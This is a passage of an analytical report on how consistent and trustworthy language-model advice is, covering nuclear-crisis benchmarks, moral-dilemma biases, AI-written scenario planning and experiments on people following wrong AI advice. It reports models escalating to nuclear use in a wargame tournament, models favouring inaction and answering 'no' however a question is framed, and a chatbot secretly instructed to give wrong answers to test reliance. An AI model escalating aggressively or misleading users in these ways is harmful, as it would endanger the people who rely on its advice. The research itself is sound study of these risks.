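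The more consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%). A model's behaviour on one subject also did not predict its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Proliferation was the only subject on which the models gave nearly the same answer every time, which was not to pursue nuclear weapons.

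### Different states and different framings

The models' choices depended strongly on which state was named in otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea had to decide, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude did so for France and Pakistan.

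Different advice for different countries is inconsistent only if their situations count as the same case. States have different doctrines, and some, such as Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A human adviser would take doctrine into account too. But the models may only be repeating how their training texts describe each country, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

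To test framing, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly, by 5.4 points. A threat to a state's survival is relevant information, so some increase could be reasonable. Mentioning a strike that was already among the options should matter less, but the researchers always added the two sentences together, so the results don't show which one changed the answers.

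The benchmark's fixed answer options also limit what these figures can show, since real advisers can propose conditions, consult allies or ask for more information. In a rerun of a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent inconsistency on arms control may therefore come from making models choose between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" when neither fitted.

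The order of the options changed on every run, so disagreement between runs can come from random sampling or sensitivity to order. Order seems to have mattered little in most cases. But Llama picked the second-listed option in 65% of its arms control answers, while a model unaffected by order would pick it half the time. The 65% rate is consistent with Llama choosing the second option regardless of its content on about 30% of questions. This sensitivity to order probably helps explain why its five runs agreed on only 49% of these prompts.

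The scenarios have no correct answers, so the results can't show which model gives the best advice. No human experts answered them either, so it's unknown whether a panel of officials would agree more often than the models did. The panel might not, given how much judges and clinicians vary in their decisions. The figures apply only to the versions tested, most of which developers have since replaced.

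### Do a model's choices fit one set of preferences?

Coherence also requires preferences that do not conflict, and researchers can look for conflicts without knowing which option is best.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven recent models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. For each model and subject, the study used some of the choices to fit a single ranking, with a numerical value for each outcome, and used that ranking to predict the remaining choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%. Models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1, gave largely coherent answers to these simple comparisons. However, the preferences failed to work as incentives in the paper's behavioural experiments, so a consistent ranking is a poor guide to what a model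 does when given a task.

Economists have a stricter test for choices under a budget. Suppose a charity asks a model how to spend €100 a week on food parcels and blankets. In the first week parcels cost €10 and blankets €20, and the model recommends 2 parcels and 4 blankets. In the second week the prices are reversed, and it recommends 4 parcels and 2 blankets. Each basket cost €100 when the model recommended it. But the second basket would have cost only €80 in the first week, and the first basket only €80 in the second, so each week the model recommended the more expensive of the two. No fixed preference for having more of both goods can produce these two choices.

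The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several choices. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some stable set of preferences could have produced them. An efficiency index measures how badly choices violate the axiom, based on how far the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before the contradiction disappears. An index of 1 normally means no contradiction. For the charity, the budgets must shrink to 80% of their original size, so the index is 0.8.

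*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory behind consistency tests assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets. Tests of language models have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase, and it is debatable how well this works. A model could also pass while giving bad advice, for example if it recommended spending everything on blankets at any price.

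### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

A model can also contradict itself in a predictable direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran two further comparisons with about 480 people each. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, favouring inaction over action. (This is different from an omission error, which is made by someone relying on a system.) Most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

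404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting?", its advice depends entirely on which question the person asks. In dilemmas from an online forum, switching between such wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

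These biases probably come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. Both biases appeared in the chatbot version, but not in the raw model or in a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers a single model family, but it suggests that people who reward pleasant or cautious answers during training can introduce a bias without noticing.

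Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 218 dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell him to proceed. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both questions lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The rate of these double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In all three families with a small and a large model, the larger one had a lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the small model and 11% for the large one.

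These rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. "No" always means inaction here, so the figures also can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no". A low rate doesn't always mean a model is consistent, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time, which is just as contradictory.

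Asking the models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, made double refusals less common on average. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it made them more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already written "no" tends to use the later steps to justify that answer. The first two prompts also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the drop in double refusals was a switch from one contradiction to another.

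### Does averaging solve the problem?

If single answers are noisy, one possible remedy is to ask many times and combine the results. Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste tested this on business strategy, in a study that Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* summarises. They used 60 business models written by AI and 60 submitted to a competition, and asked language models which of two in the same industry was more likely to succeed, presenting every pair in both orders.

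Single evaluations were inconsistent. The share of pairs on which a model picked the same business in both orders ranged from 29.9% to 80.9%, depending on the model and prompt. Choosing at random would give about 50%. A model scores below that if it tends to pick whichever business comes first, or whichever comes second, because its choice then changes with the order.

The researchers then combined evaluations across several models, prompts and assigned roles, such as founder or investor. The combined ratings correlated at about .67 with those of human experts in both parts of the study. The top-rated business matched the experts' top choice in 5 of 10 industries in the first part and 4 of 10 in the second. Increasing the number of evaluations helped more than increasing their variety.

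As with the insurance assessors' estimates, averaging removes noise but not a shared bias. With several language models, a rating's error has three parts: an error *b* that all the models share, an error particular to one model, with standard deviation *s*, and random variation between runs, with standard deviation *r*. If the last two are independent and average out to zero, then for *M* models with *R* runs each,

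expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*M* + *r*²/(*MR*).

Suppose *b* is 10, *s* is 6 and *r* is 12, on a scale of 100. One answer from one model has an expected squared error of 100 + 36 + 144 = 280. Averaging 100 runs of that model reduces the error to about 137, and spreading the 100 runs over five models reduces it to about 109. Adding more runs and models cannot reduce it below 100.

*Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) cites Doshi and colleagues for the claim that aggregating answers "addresses individual-response bias". Aggregation does address a bias peculiar to one order, prompt or model, but not a bias that most models share. Models with similar training texts and chatbot training can be expected to share some biases. Cheung and colleagues found the preference for "no" in most of the models they tested, so an average over those models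 would keep it.

Majority voting can worsen a bias that runs of a model share. If a model gives the wrong answer in 60% of runs, the majority of five runs is wrong about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. The majority answer is also more consistent than a single answer, so a user who takes consistency as a sign of accuracy would trust it more.

The correlation of .67 measures how closely the language models' business ratings agreed with those of experts, not whether the businesses succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were accurate. If experts and language models both overrate fashionable industries, their ratings will agree but be wrong.

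How many times a model needs to be run depends on the task. Earlier work cited in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that about five runs make test results on ordinary questions much steadier, but the paper argues that games against an opponent need more because each move depends on the other side's. Five runs are also weak evidence of what a model usually recommends for a single decision. If it recommends approval 70% of the time, there is a 16% chance that it will recommend refusal in at least three of five runs.

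A user can cancel or expose some of the biases that models share by asking a question both ways. Presenting two businesses in both orders balances out a preference for the first one, and asking both "should she leave?" and "should she stay?" exposes a habit of answering "no". But this only works for biases that somebody has thought of. If every model overrates confidently written business plans, changing the order of the plans will not reveal it. An investor would need records of which businesses survived to detect that bias.

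## What happens when AI writes the scenarios that people plan with?

Language models make scenario planning faster and supply more material for it, but researchers have barely tested whether the resulting decisions are better. The main danger is that people treat a detailed story as a forecast or consider only the futures and options the model listed.

### Preparing for several futures

Scenario planners, unlike forecasters, describe several plausible futures and ask how a plan would do in each. Preparing for more than the expected future is a central principle of the field, according to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the techniques.

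Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, for policies whose effects would last decades. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, applied scenarios to war. In 1965 he described a ladder of 44 steps by which a crisis could escalate to all-out nuclear war, so that people could think about such a crisis before they were in one. The oil company Shell took up scenario planning in the late 1960s, and other companies noticed when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios, according to the short history in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

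Workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran for American transport agencies show how the method works. Experts split into groups, and each group studied one scenario of the next 30 years. Each expert then divided 100 points among the proposed investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The groups then compared their results. Suppose a port is considering a rail link and a deeper harbour. The comparison might show that the rail link is useful in every scenario, which makes it a robust investment, but that the deeper harbour is worth building only if ships get larger.

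### How a language model joins the process

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how the Finnish food producer Fazer and Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, used language models for this work. Two of the four authors work for these companies.

Unum began with what the article calls the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's strategy already takes for granted. The strategy team found these assumptions in a survey and interviews with executives, and grouped them into 15 topics, such as the future of British healthcare. Language models suggested data sources on each topic, and the team read the sources itself.

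Specialists from across the company then attended a one-day workshop, where they received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it destroys jobs. They worked out chains of events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. The team chose two main uncertainties from these chains: how AI would affect the demand for workers, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. A language model wrote the narratives only after these steps, describing life in Britain in 2040 under the ghost scenario and three alternatives. The team also made a three-minute AI video of each scenario, and the executives used the four scenarios to test their strategy.

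Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and by 50% at Fazer.

At Unum, people chose the uncertainties and the model did research and writing. A company can give a model much more of the work. For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim asked GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It suggested that AI could offer more personal teaching, employers could come to prefer practical skills, and students could switch to online courses and short qualifications. When asked how a school could thrive in the first scenario, GPT-4 produced a six-point plan that included partnerships with AI companies. The researchers judged the scenarios reasonable and most of the output similar to what a business student would write.

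UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes three ways to prompt a model for scenarios. A manager can ask for all the scenarios at once, or take the model through trends, then uncertainties, then scenarios. The third way adds a round in which the model criticises and revises its own work. The article also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum and OECD survey of 167 foresight experts, in which scenario development was one of the main uses of AI, at 63%.

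It matters which steps of scenario planning people do themselves and which they leave to AI. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four scenarios, and none of them covers a future that depends on a third uncertainty. An executive who reads four polished scenarios can easily notice an implausible sentence, but is much less likely to notice that a person or a model left out the uncertainty that will decide the company's future.

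### More ideas, higher ratings and more confidence

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared scenario workshops with and without AI. Three Taiwanese firms each held a four-hour workshop. Ten managers at one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, while 22 at the other two used a tool built on Google's Gemini.

The workshops with AI listed an average of 25.5 outside forces that could affect the firm, compared with 14 in the workshop without it. They also produced 12.5 strategic options on average, compared with 7. All three workshops ended with three scenarios. Managers who used AI were more likely to call the workshop an efficient use of time, and they rated their decisions higher in quality.

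These results are weak evidence that the same would happen elsewhere. The study compared ideas from one workshop with ideas from two others, and the firms differed in more than their use of AI. Wu reports p-values of .055 and .088 for the differences in forces and options, but the test statistics in the same table imply about .15 and .20. The managers also judged the quality of their own decisions, and nobody checked how the decisions turned out. The extra options on a longer list could include one that saves the firm, or they could all be variants of an option it already had.

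Csaszar and colleagues used outside judges instead. They took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up programme, which had accepted five and rejected five. For each plan, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest: the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also corrected the spelling and grammar of the original plans so that careless writing would not lower their ratings. Then 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it.

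On average, the AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and raters were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the programme. The whole advantage came from the plans the programme had rejected, where the AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. The AI versions of accepted plans scored the same overall as the originals. Weak planners may therefore gain more from a model than strong planners do. But the model started from a problem that a person had identified, and the raters judged how attractive the plans were, not whether the businesses would survive.

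In a second study, the researchers had a model rate 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition, explaining about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. As with the business ratings by Doshi and colleagues, this correlation measures agreement with experts rather than the plans' success.

*Beyond Black Boxes* is more informative about reliance, because it compares changes in people's plans with changes in their confidence. It presents Aristotle, a system of ten specialised AI assistants that helps managers develop a strategy as a theory of how a business would create value. The experiment used three of the assistants: one that directs each question to the right assistant, one that proposes theories, and one that explains and advises.

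The 976 participants were managers recruited online. Each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, and estimated its chance of success. They then revised the plan alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which ran on the same model. Two experts rated both versions without knowing which group the plans came from.

| Change compared with revising alone | With GPT-4o | With Aristotle |
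|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by experts from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points (p = .057) | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the plan, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |

Aristotle made managers more confident in plans that were no better on average. GPT-4o increased both quality and confidence. In questionnaires, both groups also said they were more inclined to rely on AI than before.

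Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, Aristotle raised the expert-rated quality of plans by 0.42 points. These managers' confidence also rose, by 0.39 points, although the abstract describes the improvement as coming "without confidence inflation". Among the 113 participants with doctorates, Aristotle raised estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points but did not clearly improve the quality of plans. In this group, 64% of those who used Aristotle sent it only one message, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o.

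The researchers deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a simple task and a reduced system, so a fuller version of Aristotle could do better. The participants had no stake in the business they were planning, though the best third earned a bonus. An executive might check the advice more carefully when her own company's money is at risk, or she might be too busy to check it.

### When models play the adversary

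A planner can also have a language model play a rival and let the scenario develop move by move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with a nuclear crisis between two fictional states modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led the states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

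In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that were adapted from Kahn's ladder and ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, some actions went further than the model had chosen. A state won outright if it gained enough territory. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

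The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

| Model | Open-ended games won against other models | Deadline games won against other models | Share of all its games in which it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
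| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The nuclear weapons used here were usually tactical. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to full nuclear war.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and always lost to the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it reached nuclear use in every game and won most of them. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

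However, GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models, winning 6. If those wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects.

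The rules probably account for part of the behaviour too. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action generally gained territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so conceding usually meant losing ground. Real governments can exchange concessions, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. When the game has a deadline, a player that is behind on the last turn also has nothing to lose from a nuclear gamble, whereas a real leader would have to live with the consequences.

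A staff officer who wants to know how a real adversary would behave will also get different answers from different models. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. The transcripts would not show which model behaved more like the real government, and running more games with one model would only give a better estimate of how that model plays.

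The type of exercise also matters. Nuclear use occurred in 64% of GPT-5.2's games in Payne's study, but the model chose it in under 2% of its answers on escalation in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark of eight models. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. With an independent 2% chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, 28% of games would include nuclear use. That is well below 64%, so the number of turns probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The rules, the opponent and the pressure of the story probably matter too.

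Two earlier studies also give reason for caution. As Payne summarises them, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models in the second study also reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. They failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a particular adversary.

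Payne argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning, and his tournament had no human players. A planner can still take an idea from it, such as that a rival known for restraint could become dangerous as a deadline approaches, and look for historical cases of this. But the share of games in which that happened is not an estimate of how likely a real government is to behave that way.

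### Why a detailed story seems likely

Suppose a chocolate maker asks a model for a scenario. It writes that a dry year cuts the cocoa harvest, exporters hold back their stocks, the price of cocoa doubles, supermarkets refuse to pay more for chocolate, and the company has to close a factory. Say the first event has an 80% chance, and each later event has an 80% chance if the one before it happens. The chance of the whole story is then

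0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Every step is likely, but the story as a whole is twice as likely to be wrong as right. Adding a strike at the factory, also with an 80% chance, would reduce it to 26%. In general, for two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A* happens) ≤ P(*A*).

Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing, because each event seems to explain the next, but it can never make the story more probable. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events on its own the "conjunction fallacy".

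The risk of closing a factory can be much higher than 33%, though, because a factory could also close because of a crop disease, a new competitor or a fire. The total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could close. A planner deciding how much to spend on keeping the factory open needs that total, but reading a single narrative encourages her to think about the probability of that one story.

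People made this mistake long before language models existed. But a model can add names, dates and dialogue in seconds, and users ask it to. Fazer, for example, found it helpful to prompt the model to make a description of the future "more captivating". Fazer also asked for reasons the scenario might be implausible and had outside experts review the descriptions, which gave its managers some protection.

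Scenario planners can answer that a good scenario only has to be plausible, not probable, which is the standard in the Oxford method that Fazer and Unum followed. This is a fair defence as long as people use the scenario only to test a plan, but eventually the company has to decide how much money to put towards each future. UNSW BusinessThink describes a framework in which managers rate every scenario from 1 to 5 for probability, along with its effect on the business, its urgency and how far it would disrupt the strategy. If a vivid story seems more likely than it is, managers will rate its probability too high and carry that error into the budget.

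Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, since people judge likelihood partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Phadnis and colleagues tested a related effect on professionals in their workshops. They randomly assigned the experts within each type of organisation to scenarios. The experts read about their scenario, watched a video and discussed it. Before and after doing so, they said whether the agency should make each investment over the next 30 years.

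The experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they were given, and less favourable if it wasn't. The size of the change depended on how confident they had been beforehand. Some change is reasonable, because an expert can learn from a scenario about uses of a railway that she hadn't considered. But the question was about the real next 30 years, and being assigned a scenario at random is no evidence that it is more likely to happen. People wrote these scenarios, so the result doesn't show whether AI-written ones have a stronger or weaker effect. It suggests that whoever decides which scenario a leader reads first has some influence over what the leader recommends.

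### Options that nobody lists

The three threats to business schools that GPT-4 listed are all sensible, but they all concern rival ways to learn or to prove one's skills. None involves a halt to visas for foreign students, a fall in the number of young people, or a cut in student loans. A dean who planned for these three threats could feel well prepared and still lose a third of her students to a change in visa rules.

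The prompt was partly responsible here, since it specified exactly three events. Csaszar and colleagues note that a user can ask for any number of scenarios, and that GPT-4 produced many distinct ones before repeating itself. They also had it act as a devil's advocate against a business school's plan to specialise in technology, and it generated 15 objections, including the risk that the courses would soon be out of date. Used this way, a model can widen the range of options that people consider, and it can provide objections that employees might not raise with the chief executive for fear of harming their careers.

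A list can therefore widen or narrow people's thinking, depending on the ideas they already had and how they use it. A manager with two ideas gains from a list of twelve, but a team that would have spent a day arguing about what could go wrong may instead spend it ranking the model's suggestions. Wu's count of options can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't show which ideas the managers with AI would have had on their own.

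A longer list of scenarios doesn't help much if they all leave out the same thing. Csaszar and colleagues mention the concern that models trained on past text will tend to reproduce conventional strategies. If competing firms use similar models, they could also prepare for the same futures and overlook the same ones.

### Does reading several scenarios help?

The best argument for scenarios is that they can make people less sure of their forecasts. A manager asked for a range that will almost certainly contain next year's profit margin might answer 8% to 12%. Such ranges tend to be too narrow, so the true figure falls outside them more often than people expect. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios change these ranges. Business students made forecasts on strategic issues of their own choice, such as profit margins or market shares, and widened their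 ranges after working with several scenarios.

Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an unusual future seem more likely than it is, which offsets the overconfidence that would have led people to ignore it. This bias, the conjunction fallacy, can therefore be useful to a manager who reads several stories that point in different directions. If she reads only one, or several that share an assumption, nothing offsets the bias.

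The effect can also reverse. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker found that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they did not believe the reasons. If executives find an AI-written catastrophe scenario absurd, they could likewise become more certain that nothing unusual will happen.

Other studies don't consistently support the hopeful result. Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no control group. They also describe an experiment with a control group, by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in which psychology students became more confident in their forecasts after reading one or more scenarios. These students forecast matters such as the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead, which they probably knew less about than Schoemaker's students knew about their chosen issues.

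In the transport workshops, experts were about as confident overall after seeing several scenarios as before. At an American port, 198 of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. The experts came to prefer more flexible ways of making an investment, which is sensible when the future is uncertain. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies were using them for real planning.

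There is very little direct evidence on whether leaders defer to AI-written scenarios. Wu counted ideas and asked managers for their opinions, Csaszar and colleagues had investors rate plans, and the Aristotle experiment used online participants and an imaginary start-up. None of these studies gave leaders an AI-written scenario with a known flaw and recorded whether their plans relied on it.

The closest example is an anecdote that UNSW BusinessThink reports from George Shinkle, a professor who studies scenario analysis. A mid-sized manufacturer had dull, business-as-usual scenarios about its supply chain. It used AI to turn them into a vivid account of a year-long blockade, and its executives then invested in local suppliers and more resilient digital systems. Shinkle presents this as a success, and it may have been one, since local suppliers can be worth having even without a blockade.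 But the anecdote doesn't include an estimate of how likely the blockade was, and we can't tell from it what the executives would have done after reading an equally vivid account of another disaster.

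## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments where researchers deliberately made an AI system give wrong advice, people who consulted it usually followed that advice, in some cases about four times out of five. How often over-reliance happens in practice also depends on how often real systems are wrong, so these rates don't measure it. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

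### What a person has to do to add value

Suppose a system recommends yes or no on 100 loan applications and is right on 80. An officer who always agrees with it is also right on 80. A second officer overrules 10 of the system's 20 errors and 5 of its 80 correct answers. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling an error always gives the right one. She gains 10 correct decisions and loses 5, so she is right on 85, more than the system, even though she followed half of its wrong recommendations.

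A third officer scores 70 when he works alone. With the system, he overrules 6 of its errors and 11 of its correct answers, which gives him 75. The system makes him more accurate, but the bank would do better by following it every time.

In general, if *a* is again the share of correct advice, *u* the rate of rejecting correct advice and *o* the rate of accepting wrong advice, a person improves on the system in yes-or-no cases only if

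(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *au*.

A reviewer improves on the system's accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. If the system is right 80% of the time, she has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects correct advice, and if it is right 95% of the time, at more than 19 times the rate. For example, a reviewer who corrects 4 of the 95% system's 5 errors in 100 cases but also rejects 5 of its 95 correct answers gets 94 right, one fewer than the system alone. An organisation therefore needs to know how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

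### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Much of the early research on this problem concerned aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design.

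Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave the wrong instruction on another 6. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

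Students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. They also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (65%) although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time.

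The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In Skitka's figures, this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, and students without it averaged 83.68. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students reacted in the same way to a less reliable aid, it would stop improving their overall results once it failed on about 20% of events.

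Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the findings as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. The findings show that a warning and accurate instruments do not always stop people from following a faulty aid. But the volunteers were students, not trained pilots, and a cockpit designer would also have to count the events that the aid helped them handle.

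### Puzzles with a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time. The table shows the results of the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, and the third, held online. In the third, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

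| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed wrong advice after consulting the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The last column counts only puzzles on which the participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and they followed its advice on 79.8% of the puzzles where they did so. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer (0.528 × 0.798).

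The accuracy figures for when the AI was right or wrong include puzzles on which participants did not consult the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes a gain of 25 percentage points when people consulted the AI and it was correct. But the paper reports that gain across all puzzles for which correct advice was available, whether or not people asked for it. The gain was probably larger among those who asked.

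Shaw and Nave also pooled the three experiments. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Unlike the loan officer, participants who rejected wrong advice could still be wrong, because the puzzles have many possible answers.

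Some of the errors that followed the AI's wrong advice would have happened anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves. The harm is better measured by the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with wrong advice. Overall, access to the chatbot raised accuracy to about 51%, although the chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles. Based on these results, access would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold would be higher for people who are good at a task, because they would get more answers right without AI.

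Participants could not easily tell when the chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more puzzles with wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their data show which answers people adopted, but not how closely people scrutinised them, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and mistakenly found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

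### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure reduced accuracy both on a puzzle without AI, from 46.9% to 32.6%, and on puzzles with it, from 51.9% to 38.9%. However, people who used the AI regularly and received correct advice were still correct 71.3% of the time under the time limit.

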